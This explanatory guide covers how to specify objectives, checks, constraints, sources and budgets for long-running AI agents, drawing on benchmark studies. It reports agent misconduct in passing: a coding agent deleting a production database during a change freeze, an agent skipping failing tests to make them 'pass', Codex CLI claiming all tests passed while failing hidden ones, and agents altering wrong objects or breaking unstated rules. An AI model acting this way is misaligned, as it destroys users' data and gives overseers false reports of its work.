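# Specifying objectives, authoritative sources and budgets for long-running AI agent tasks

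## What a task specification is and why long runs depend on it

A task specification is everything a person settles before an AI agent starts work: the result wanted, how someone will check it, what the agent must avoid, which sources it should trust, how much it may spend, and when it should ask or stop. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a command or searching a database, and reading the results. People now give agents jobs that last hours or days, mostly unsupervised. When the requester has left something out, the agent usually guesses.

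The request "produce the quarterly report" is ambiguous at a company whose financial year begins in April, because the first quarter could mean April to June or, on the calendar, January to March. An agent that wrongly assumes the calendar quarter at its second step will fetch the wrong months of sales, total them, compare the totals with the wrong earlier quarter, chart the comparison and write a commentary on the charts. It may do all of this without making another mistake. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent in this position that spends 30 actions on the wrong table before the error is discovered, work that one question at step two could have saved.

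Gulati and colleagues also model how such an error spreads. They define commitment, C(t), as the share of the agent's first t actions that depend on the missing piece of information. Supplying that piece at step t is worth at most its value at the start multiplied by 1 − C(t). Suppose that 24 of the first 30 actions depended on the dates of the quarter. Commitment is then 0.8, so a correction after action 30 is worth at most a fifth of what it would have been worth at the start. They expect commitment to climb fastest when the agent has misunderstood the goal or the setting, because those shape every later choice. They expect it to climb more evenly when the agent lacks a data source, which affects only the steps that use the data. The model assumes that nobody can undo a committed action, which is about right for an email to the board but too strict for a table that the agent can rebuild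 with extra work.

On a long run, nobody is sitting beside the agent to catch a mistake early. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 documented incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent completes between the points where a person is involved. In one case, from July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's production database during an explicit freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. A clear instruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey, but without one the agent has nothing to follow.

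### How a run works

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that runs its actions, supplies its context and controls when it continues or stops. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this arrangement as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Each pass through the loop usually contains a tool call, which is the model's request for the harness to perform an action, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message, and return the result.

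Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, so a thousand-word memo is roughly 1,700 tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can read and write in one call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out, and their results can exhaust the window. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of the work with a summary. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose details whose importance appears only later. For example, it might omit a remark in the original request that the financial year starts in April.

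A session is one continuous stretch of work with a single running history. A new session has no memory of the last one except what the harness loads into it, so Anthropic had its agents hand over context through files in an experiment with multi-hour coding.

Experiments on agents often report pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds. For someone who plans to run a job only once, this overstates the chance of success. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that all three attempts will succeed only about 42% of the time.

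### The parts of a task specification

| Part | Question it answers | In the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What result does the requester want, and for what use? | A report on April–June sales for the board to read before its July meeting |
| Success criteria and checks | What must be true for the task to count as done, and how will anyone find out? | Regional totals add up to the ledger total; a script compares them |
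| Constraints | What must the agent do or avoid along the way? | Change nothing in the ledger; send nothing outside the finance team |
| Authoritative sources | Which source should the agent believe on which matter? | The ledger outranks the sales dashboard on revenue |
| Budgets | How much time, money, computation and exploration may the agent use? | Two hours and $20 |
| Rules for asking and stopping | When should the agent consult a person, proceed on an assumption, or give up? | Ask if two definitions of revenue are in use; stop if the ledger is still open |

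A success criterion is easy to confuse with its check. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes by announcing that it has booked a flight. The criterion is that a reservation exists, and the check is to look for it in the airline's database rather than rely on the agent's announcement.

For example, *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The objective was to match every feature of an established solver called CLASS, in a form that lets other software calculate how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. The success criterion was agreement with CLASS to within 0.1%, because CLASS and the other standard solver typically agree with each other about that closely. The agent built its tests using the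 CLASS source code as the authority. Sample instructions forbade saving code that broke passing tests, and sample scripts capped a job at 48 hours. The scripts also included a loop that sent the agent back to work when it claimed to have finished, for up to 20 rounds.

After a few days, the new solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its various outputs, though the agreement was not acceptable in every regime. The stated criterion rightly covered the entire range of the physical parameters, but for part of that time the agent tested its code at only one setting.

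*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) divides the specification differently, treating it as a formal contract with seven components, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). These are inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resources, time, success criteria and termination conditions. Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met add up to at least a chosen threshold. For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8, a report that failed only the last criterion would still pass. A requester who considers every criterion essential therefore has to set the threshold to the sum of all the weights.

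Ye and Tan emphasize resources and termination because of cases such as a research system in late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition. But Ye and Tan's seven components don't include a ranking of sources that disagree or a rule for consulting a person, and an agent working on the quarterly report would need both.

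### Silent misinterpretation

Silent misinterpretation means acting on a reading the requester did not intend, without asking about it or reporting the choice. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a head of state who asks an AI assistant to prepare a letter to a defence ministry. The head of state does not say whether the letter should start preparations or order action, because the difference seems obvious. The assistant picks the more serious reading, and nothing in the exchange shows that it made a choice.

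*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. In about 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In a typical case, a developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. A language model attributed 44% of the misreadings to a consequential gap in the developer's request, but its classifications of cause matched those of human experts only 72% of the time. A larger limitation is that the study could count only problems that developers noticed and complained about in the conversation. It therefore omits misreadings that nobody caught, and those without obvious signs are the most likely to be missed.

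Several other failures produce the same wrong report and call for different remedies. An agent may understand the request but be unable to carry it out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases from its classification of delegation failures, which is based on users' Reddit posts. A failed test does not show whether the agent was unable to do the task or the request left something out. Anthropic cites coding benchmark tasks that asked for a script without naming the folder it belonged in, although the tests checked only one location. A capable agent could fail those tasks, and the remedy was to name the folder in the request rather than use a stronger model.

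Suppose instead that the agent builds the calendar-quarter report and writes at the top, "I have assumed calendar quarters." It has still misread the request, but the requester can see the error in seconds and have the agent redo the report before the board meets to discuss the wrong figures.

An agent may also understand what the requester wants but satisfy the check without doing the work. Mittal and colleagues call this deceptive optimization and quote a user whose agent, told to make failing tests pass, marked them to be skipped. Rewording the objective would help little in that case because the agent had understood it, so the check needs to be fixed instead. It is often hard to tell from outside whether an agent acted deliberately, and the category describes how the episode looked to the user. In the same researchers' survey of 73 experienced users, respondents rated the most severe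 failures as the hardest to notice.

### What a request can leave out

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts missing information into four kinds, based on how agents failed on 33 office tasks in a simulated software company. A request lacks goal information when the agent cannot tell what to deliver or what counts as finished. For example, "write the summary" does not specify the reader or the length. A request lacks constraint information when the rules or thresholds are unclear, as in "list top customers", where "top" might mean revenue or number of orders. "Use the latest dataset" lacks input information because the agent does not know which dataset to use or where to find it. "Send the report to the team" lacks context, the local knowledge that would tell the agent which team is meant and whether to use email or chat.

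The quarterly report can have all of these problems at once. Whether the board expects three pages or a workbook is part of the goal. The minimum size for a sales region to appear in the tables is a constraint, the ledger's location is an input, and the company's definition of "quarter" is context. The four categories overlap (the meaning of "top" could be either context or a constraint), so they are more useful as a checklist for rereading a request than as a way to classify its contents.

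Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for requests that an agent cannot complete without the missing fact, and treat requests with several valid readings as a separate problem, ambiguity. This distinction is less useful to the person setting a task. The finance department knows exactly what it means by "quarter", but the agent sees several possible readings, and under either label the request lacks something the agent needs.

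Removing even one or two such details often made capable agents fail tasks they could otherwise complete. Vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out. When the researchers replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file" or "an appropriate color", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail sometimes let them notice that something was missing. The researchers compared the wordings on only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, but the result suggests an easy precaution. A requester who does not know a detail should say so instead of using a vague phrase.

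### Why no specification is complete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why making a specification longer will not by itself make it complete. The paper draws on the economics of contracts, which studies how one person gets another to act on their behalf. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, which fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. People do not foresee every circumstance, planning and drafting for the unlikely ones is not worth the effort, and some conditions are hard to describe clearly or impossible for a court to verify. Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. If a farmer promises 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither side intends the farmer to deliver after a hurricane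 destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

These reasons apply almost unchanged to an agent's task. Someone requesting a quarterly report will not foresee that one subsidiary switched currencies in May, will not spend a day listing such events, and cannot define in testable terms what makes a commentary read well to a board.

People can work under incomplete contracts because the society around them supplies the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns reward for moving boxes across a room and a vase later appears in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover, paid by the box under a contract that never mentions vases, walks around it. The mover understands that the contract implicitly forbids breaking things, and that doing so could lead to a claim for damages,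 a lost job, a bad reputation or shame. A general rule to disturb as little as possible would not be an adequate substitute. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, the mover should let the vase break, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients. Human movers work this out by predicting what their community would condemn.

An agent may fill a gap in the specification differently, either because it does not know the norm or because the penalty does not influence its behavior. Ye and Tan note that harnesses typically create an agent for one task and then discard it, so punishing it afterwards is of no use. They rely on limits enforced by software instead. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare the implied authority of a human agent in law with an AI system working from an imperfect objective.

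The 2018 argument concerned machines that learn from a numerical reward. Today's agents are language models trained on vast amounts of human writing, and many of them would steer around the vase, so the argument is somewhat weaker for norms that everyone shares. It still applies almost fully to local conventions, where general knowledge can mislead. For example, a model that follows common usage may well choose calendar quarters. Anthropic lists falsely assuming shared context among the usual faults of instructions.

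Leaving a requirement unstated is risky even when the agent could discover it for itself. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements. In one, the instruction was "Delete old documents to free up space", and the user would expect the agent to spare active projects and files without a backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The test set includes only tasks that at least one leading model failed, which lowers the score, and the leading models tested date from 2025, so the score is a poor guide to the current failure rate. It is still good evidence that an agent can miss an unstated requirement even when it has the means to discover it.

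In contract theory, parties also sometimes leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later, and they agree to renegotiate when they do. In a task specification, the rules for asking the requester questions serve the same purpose as that agreement. A requester who doesn't yet know whether the board wants a forecast can leave it out of the objective if they instruct the agent to ask before writing that part.

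## What missing details cost, and how to find the ones that matter

Some missing details ruin a job while others make no difference, so a requester with limited time needs to know which details to write down first. In *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI scored the details in each request before removing any, then measured how much worse agents performed without them.

### Scoring the details in a request

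A language model first divides the request into short segments, such as a filename, a threshold or a date range, and gives each one two scores. Criticality is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail, 0.5 if it would make the result worse, and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. Guessability is 0 if the agent has no way to work the value out, 0.5 if it could discover the value by looking around, and 1 if the value is a standard default or appears elsewhere in the request. The scores combine into a priority:

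priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A detail scores zero if a mistake would be harmless, and also if the agent would get it right anyway.

In one request from the study, the agent must open a folder of attendance records, calculate each employee's total earnings for April from april-attendance-data.csv and salary-rates.pdf, and create april-payroll.xlsx with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings".

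| Detail | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the output file | 1 | 0: the agent cannot know it | 1 |
| Name of the attendance file | 1 | 0.5: the agent can list the folder | 0.5 |
| Instruction to calculate total earnings | 1 | 1: the column heading implies it | 0 |

The scores for the attendance file come from the study, and the other two rows apply its scoring rules. The output filename ranks first because an automatic test looks for a file with exactly that name. A payroll manager could cope with a different filename and would probably care more about how to treat unpaid leave, which the request never mentions. The formula can rank only details that somebody has thought of, so a requester who scores a draft by hand should include facts they have not yet written down and judge failure by the result's purpose.

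The scores are predictions, so Pu and colleagues tested them by running agents several times on each altered request. They recorded each run's end state, meaning which checkpoints it passed and failed. If every run failed, they called the altered request outcome-critical. If at least one run succeeded but the end states differed, they called it divergent, and if all the runs succeeded in the same way, they called it benign. The released set holds 285 altered requests, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They come from office tasks in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro), and tasks that require the agent to choose among many connected tools (MCP-Atlas).

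### What agents lost, and what they recovered by asking

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass@3 of 100% with complete requests and 47% when details were missing. Its pass@3 on the incomplete requests rose to 78% when it could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original request and answered only questions about the missing details.

| Model | Complete request | Details missing | Details missing, agent may ask | Reported question rate | Gain per question |
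|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The last column divides the rise in pass@3, in percentage points, by the number of questions asked. GPT-5.2 needed about 14 questions for each point it regained, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed about six. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro is uncertain because the paper's main results, used in the table above, show a gain of 26 points from asking questions, while a breakdown by type of missing information shows 31. The difference comes from the outcome-critical requests, where the paper reports Gemini's success rate when it could ask questions as 52% in one place and 62% in another.

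Asking helped much less elsewhere. On the office tasks, the models gained 4 to 7 points. On the software repairs, GPT-5.2 fell from 88% to 69% when details were missing and rose to 91% when it could ask, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Missing details also lowered scores less on software repairs, perhaps because an agent can find some of them in the code.

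On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 61% of requests that lacked one detail and 39% of those that lacked two. Success also varied with the kind of detail missing. The model succeeded on 92% of requests that lacked background context, but on only 37% to 42% of those that lacked a constraint, an input or part of the goal. Only about a dozen requests lacked context, so this difference is less reliable than it looks.

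Pu and colleagues also used a language model to look for faults in the questions. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. That model judged that GPT-5.2 asked more than necessary in 38% of the runs where it asked anything. When told to plan before acting on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked more often, but its overall success rate with questions was slightly lower than with the simplest instructions (37% against 40%).

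An agent's beliefs about the requester's time also affect how much it asks. In one experiment, researchers added one of three notes to the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The notes described a supervisor in a live session, a user who was busy with other work but available, and an executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

| Note about the requester | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average checkpoint score |
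|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Supervisor in a live session | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Available user | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |

Compared with no note, the supervisor note led to 80 more questions and raised the score by 2.3 points, while the executive note led to 62 fewer questions and lowered the score by 6.6 points. A requester who tells an agent not to bother them therefore gives up some correct work, although that may be worthwhile for people whose time is most expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't have asked questions in 73% of 300 runs (219 runs) if it asked only 186 questions, so the question rates in the earlier table are more reliable as a ranking of models than as exact shares. The experiment did not vary the timing of answers, which Gulati and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

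In the comparison of wordings, which used the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 29.6% when the researchers deleted a detail, 27.5% when they replaced it with a generic phrase such as "appropriate format", and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague reference such as "the file". Most of the extra harm therefore came from wording that seems to refer to something definite. Deletion may also have done less harm because it sometimes left an obvious clue, which people who forget a detail rarely leave. For example, after the researchers cut "horizontally centered" from a spreadsheet task, the request read "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which would make a careful reader suspicious.

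### Why the fall does not estimate everyday losses

For MCP-Atlas, the researchers kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved at least once in three attempts, which is why those models start at 100%. This makes the comparison cleaner, because if an agent can't do a task even with full instructions, its failure doesn't show whether a missing detail mattered. But it leaves out the harder tasks that people also give agents.

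They then chose 50% of the altered requests from the outcome-critical group (those on which agents had always failed), 30% from the divergent group and 20% from the benign group. With details missing, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% of the outcome-critical requests, 73% of the divergent ones and 90% of the benign ones, or 47% overall. If the shares had been 20%, 30% and 50%, the same rates would have given about 70% overall.

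In practice, the mixture depends on which details people leave out, and it could be more or less damaging than the one tested. Before the office tasks were balanced, 146 of 233 deletions had proved outcome-critical, but the researchers had looked for important details to delete. A company therefore cannot use the drop from 100% to 47% to predict how many of its own requests will fail.

### What newer agents do with gaps

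All five models in the LHAW tables are now out of date, and newer ones are much better at noticing missing information. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, also from Scale AI, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people write three to five gaps into each of 300 database and software tasks. Many of the gaps appear only after the agent has started work. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", without a definition of "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass@3 of 91% on the database tasks when it was given all the information, and 39% when it had to realise for itself that it should ask. On the software tasks, the figures were 69% and 9%.

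In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for the test, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 80%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38%, about half the best result. It averaged 24% in the original paper, so scores are comparable only within the leaderboard. The tasks are hard because the researchers rejected any that agents could pass more than 5% of the time without asking questions. Still, the leading model fails all three attempts on a fifth of them, even with a simulated colleague who answers every well-aimed question.

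In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of gap in the same tasks. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote one complete version and six defective ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. They ran every version with five models and four harnesses, making 20,160 runs in total. The agents could ask questions but received no reply.

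| What was wrong with the request | Finished the work | Finished it and kept the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually stopped the agent from finishing, which at least makes the problem visible. Missing context added about 67,000 tokens to an average run, or roughly 60%, perhaps because agents were comparing possible sources. Missing constraints are the hardest to notice, because agents finished as often as with a complete request, but every finished run broke an unstated rule. That result partly reflects the study's design, since each task included tools that could lead the agent to break the rules. Ordinary jobs may include fewer such tools.

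GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the top two of the five models on complete requests but ranked fourth and fifth on average when requests were missing details.

In these results, leaving information out did more harm than vague wording, whereas Gemini 3 Flash in LHAW did worse with vague references than with deletions. The experiments removed different things. Pu and colleagues replaced single details, but Huang and colleagues sometimes removed the whole purpose of a task, for example by naming an input file without saying what to produce from it. They also counted a run as unfinished if the agent stopped to ask. They estimated that if those agents had received full answers, success would have risen to 36.6% for missing goals and 31.6% for vague ones, which reverses the order. That estimate assumes that an agent does as well when it gets the information by asking as when it has the complete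 request from the start. The reversal fits the idea that agents notice missing information more readily than vague wording. So a requester who will be away should write down whatever partial information they have, while one who can answer questions does better to say openly what is missing.

Vagueness about which object to act on is especially risky when the agent can delete or change things. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 software operations tasks, such as removing old branches of code or restarting a service, with 32 wordings of each request and everything else kept the same. Some wordings named the exact target, while others said something like "the old one" when several objects fitted. Across five combinations of model and harness, the agent changed the wrong object, went further than necessary, or did both in 56% to 68% of the runs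 in which it acted. Unclear targets were the main cause of wrong-object changes, and agents were barely more cautious when the wording indicated a shared or live system. The rates are high partly because nearly all the wordings were deliberately unclear and the researchers switched off approval prompts.

For reports of software faults, the most useful details appear to be concrete ones. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from fault reports in 700 trials with one open-weight model, and its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated that error messages and similar evidence of the failure contributed most to success, followed by guidance on how to make the repair, with a description of the expected behaviour lower. The estimates overlap too much to settle the order. The researchers also conclude that people don't necessarily omit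 the details that matter most, but their table shows error information missing more often than expected behaviour, while their text says the opposite. If the table is right, people most often omit the kind of detail estimated to matter most.

### What happens when someone adds a specification

*Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested the effect of adding information, whereas the experiments above removed it. Dhuri publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Five models received 50 programming tasks from finance, healthcare and insurance, once as plain requests and once with a single 267-word specification before each one. The specification listed rules that an experienced engineer in those fields would take for granted. For example, code must not store money in a number format that introduces rounding errors, every timestamp must include a time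 zone, and a payment request that arrives twice must not charge the customer twice.

Automatic checks found 148 defects of the listed kinds in the code from the plain requests and 23 in the code written with the specification. Of the 250 pairs, 100 differed, and the version written with the specification was better in 95 of those. A security scanner developed independently of the study found 53 problems without the specification and 11 with it. The models that produced the most defects without the specification improved most. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 44 defects to 9, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 12 to 4.

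This is strong evidence that stating a requirement changes whether a model meets it, but the experiment had limits. Each model wrote its code in a single reply, without tools or a chance to test it, and Dhuri did not check whether the programs worked. The experiment also did not include a comparison with 267 words of neutral text, so some of the benefit could have come from prompting the model to think for longer. In a study Dhuri cites, Garg found that on easy tasks, asking the model to reason first reproduced much of the gain from a specification.

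Other trials that Dhuri reviews found less benefit from extra text in general. Researchers at ETH Zurich tested instruction files, the standing project guidance that a harness gives to an agent, and found that they raised costs by more than 20% without generally improving success. Khatri found a similar result in 288 runs and concluded that the agents failed because they lacked programming skill, which project guidance could not supply. Dhuri argues that such files mostly describe how a team works, whereas a specification states what must be true of the result.

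Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, then put nearly the same specification into an instruction file and tested it with four coding agents on small programs. The agents produced no real defects of the listed kinds even without the file. The task descriptions already stated requirements such as amounts with two decimal places and times in a standard zone. There was a hint of this in the first study, where no model made a time-zone error on the two tasks that mentioned time zones prominently, with or without the specification. A written requirement seems to help when it adds something that the task description omits and the model wouldn't do by habit.

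The file seriously harmed the performance of one agent. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule in the file said that any operation a customer might repeat must require a unique key, so that the program could recognise repeats. Another said to do exactly what the task asked and nothing more. Codex CLI required a key even for operations whose task descriptions did not mention one, and the hidden tests failed because they never supplied one. It passed every test with a neutral file of about the same length, so the added length did not cause the failures. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, because its own tests had passed, although it had failed more than half of the hidden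 ones.

Dhuri had not noticed that the two rules could conflict, and wrote the hidden tests to fit one reading of the rules. Each agent tried each program only once in the main comparison, so nobody knows how often Codex CLI would make the same choice. But the case shows that a requirement can be sensible on its own and still damage a task when combined with others.

### Running a draft before relying on it

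The LHAW procedure suggests testing a draft specification by running it several times, comparing the results, and writing down whatever made them differ. Pu and colleagues built the procedure to produce test tasks, so using it to improve drafts is an inference from their results. The inference is reasonable because divergent results are a sign that the agent is filling a gap in different ways.

For the quarterly report, the requester could give the agent a copy of the ledger and ask for one region's figures in five separate sessions, none with access to the others' work. If three of the reports count revenue when the company sends an invoice and two count it when the customer pays, the requester adds a sentence to the draft instructions saying which to use, then runs them again. The requester can ignore differences in chart colour. The requester should also compare the agent's actions in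 each session, because a run that changed the ledger might still produce a report with correct totals. Trial runs should use copies and have no means of sending anything.

Reading the draft, or asking an agent to review it, is cheaper than a trial run but finds fewer gaps. On the HiL-Bench database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. Trinh and colleagues found that contradictions were the exception because they are often visible in the text. A review is therefore a good way to catch conflicting instructions before paying for trial runs.

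The number of runs matters. If an agent chooses a less common reading with probability p, the chance that n independent runs will include both readings is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent chooses a particular reading one time in five, three runs will reveal the disagreement about 48% of the time, five runs 67% and ten runs 89%. Three runs will usually catch an even split, but not a rare misreading. Using a small part of the job keeps the cost down but misses any gap that appears only later, such as a subsidiary with accounts in another currency.

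Runs may also differ because the agent is unreliable. Even with complete requests, the agents in AM-Bench failed almost a quarter of the time. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted failures on long tasks into seven kinds, including instruction failures. In their example, a user asks to see "churned users" (customers who have left), and the agent counts everyone who has not logged in for 30 days, although the company defines the term differently. This category also includes agents that misread a clear instruction. They found that planning and memory failures became more important as tasks grew longer. To tell the causes apart, the requester can state the suspected missing detail and repeat the runs. If the results still vary as much, the wording was probably not the cause.

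### The errors that every run shares

Agreement between runs does not show that their results are correct. If the specification for the quarterly report doesn't define the financial year, all five agents may assume calendar quarters and produce the same wrong totals. The requester would see the same agreement if the agents had all guessed correctly.

Pu and colleagues ran into this problem when they deleted details from the office tasks. In 18 of 233 cases, the altered request had become a different but reasonable task, and every run completed that task instead. In their example, a request to find users aged 18 to 34 becomes, without the ages, a request to find all users, which gives an agent no reason to hesitate. The researchers could identify such cases because they had the original request and a test of success, but someone writing a new specification has neither.

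Agreement between runs is also falsely reassuring when rules are left unstated. When constraints were missing in AM-Bench, every finished run broke one, so more runs of the same agent would only have added to the agreement.

Running the draft with a second model or harness sometimes helps, because different agents may fill a gap differently. In the trial with conflicting rules, Codex CLI would have exposed the conflict, but someone who tested the file only with the other three agents would have seen almost no harm. Agents from different developers can also share a convention, such as using the calendar quarter. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read at least one trial result in full and compare it with something the agents did not produce, such as last year's published figures for the same quarter.

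## Writing the objective, constraints and finish condition

A requester needs to arrange the details that matter so that the agent can work from them and recognise when it has finished. OpenAI recommends a six-part form in its guide to Goals, a feature of its coding agent Codex. A Goal is an objective that stays attached to a session. After each round of work, Codex compares the evidence with the objective and starts another round if the result falls short. According to OpenAI's *Prompting* page, the text of the Goal is both the opening instruction and the completion criteria, so if the requester leaves out a requirement, Codex may neither work towards it nor check it before stopping.

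### The six parts of the form

| Part | What the requester writes | Misreading it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What should be true at the end | The agent takes the task to be an activity, such as working on speed, and stops after any improvement |
| Verification surface | The test, benchmark, report or other evidence that proves the outcome | The agent picks an easier measure or relies on its own impression |
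| Constraints | What must not get worse | The agent sacrifices something the request did not mention |
| Boundaries | Which files, tools, data and other resources the agent may use | The agent assumes that it may change whatever it can reach |
| Iteration policy | How to choose the next attempt after each result | The agent repeats failed ideas, or changes so much at once that nobody can tell what helped |
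| Blocked stop condition | When to stop and report that no defensible path remains | The agent lowers the standard to get past an obstacle, or keeps trying indefinitely |

The outcome is the objective, and the verification surface is how its completion is checked. The form has no line for ranking sources that disagree, so a requester has to add one. Codex tracks the budget separately, and reaching the limit does not count as finishing. OpenAI gives examples of the form but does not compare results with and without each part.

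### From "improve performance" to a finish line

An agent told to "improve performance" has no defined stopping point. In OpenAI's rewritten version, Codex has to reduce p95 latency below 120 milliseconds on the checkout benchmark while keeping the correctness tests passing.

Latency is the time between a request and its response. The p95, or 95th percentile, is the time that 95% of requests do not exceed. To find it for 1,000 requests, sort their times from fastest to slowest and read the 950th. An average can hide slow responses. If 90 of 100 requests take 50 ms and the other ten take 400 ms, the average is only 85 ms, but the p95 is 400 ms.

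Suppose that p95 latency starts at 180 ms and the agent's first changes bring it down to 135 ms. That is a 25% improvement, and an agent with the vague instruction could reasonably report success. Under the rewritten goal it has to continue, because 135 is more than 120. Suppose that the next change brings the figure to 110 ms but a correctness test now fails, perhaps because the agent saved time by no longer checking whether an item is in stock. The agent still has not finished, because the goal requires both conditions at once:

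done = (p95 < 120 ms) and (all correctness tests pass)

A gain in speed cannot make up for a failed test. Ye and Tan's weighted contracts, by contrast, can let an agent pass despite failing one criterion. If the benchmark will not run, Codex must report the obstacle rather than declare success.

OpenAI's fuller version of this goal limits Codex to the checkout service, the benchmark's fixtures (the prepared data it runs on) and the related tests. Between attempts, Codex must record what it changed, the benchmark result and which experiment looks best to try next. If it gets stuck, it must stop and list what it tried, the evidence it gathered, the obstacle and the input it needs.

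Even this version has gaps. It allows Codex to "use" the fixtures and tests without specifying whether it may edit them, so an agent could reach 120 ms by shrinking the shopping baskets in the test data. Adding "read these but do not change them" rules this out. Benchmark results also vary, and the goal does not specify whether 118 ms in one run and 124 ms in the next would meet it. OpenAI advises requesters to explain how to handle an unreliable benchmark. One way is to require a p95 below 120 ms in each of five runs on the same machine. A p95 limit also does not restrict the slowest 5% of requests, so a shop that cares about them needs a second limit.

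### Results that do not reduce to one number

For research tasks, OpenAI recommends deciding in advance what will count as an exact, partial or blocked result. Its example is an attempt to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood. Hedging means trading to offset the risk of another investment. *Deep Hedging* examines whether neural networks can learn to hedge as well as strategies derived from mathematical models, including when each trade has a cost.

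The instruction "Reproduce the paper" would not specify which results matter or how closely they must match. An exact repeat was impossible because the paper does not supply the random seeds (the starting values for its simulations), the simulated price histories or the saved state of the trained networks. An agent might give up when it discovered this, or it might train new networks, get similar charts and report that it had reproduced the paper.

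The stronger goal told Codex to attempt every headline result and write a report that kept different kinds of result apart.

| Status | Meaning | Codex's results |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | Codex could rebuild the calculation and test it | Pricing and hedging calculations, including a reference price from the Heston model, in which the volatility of prices changes over time |
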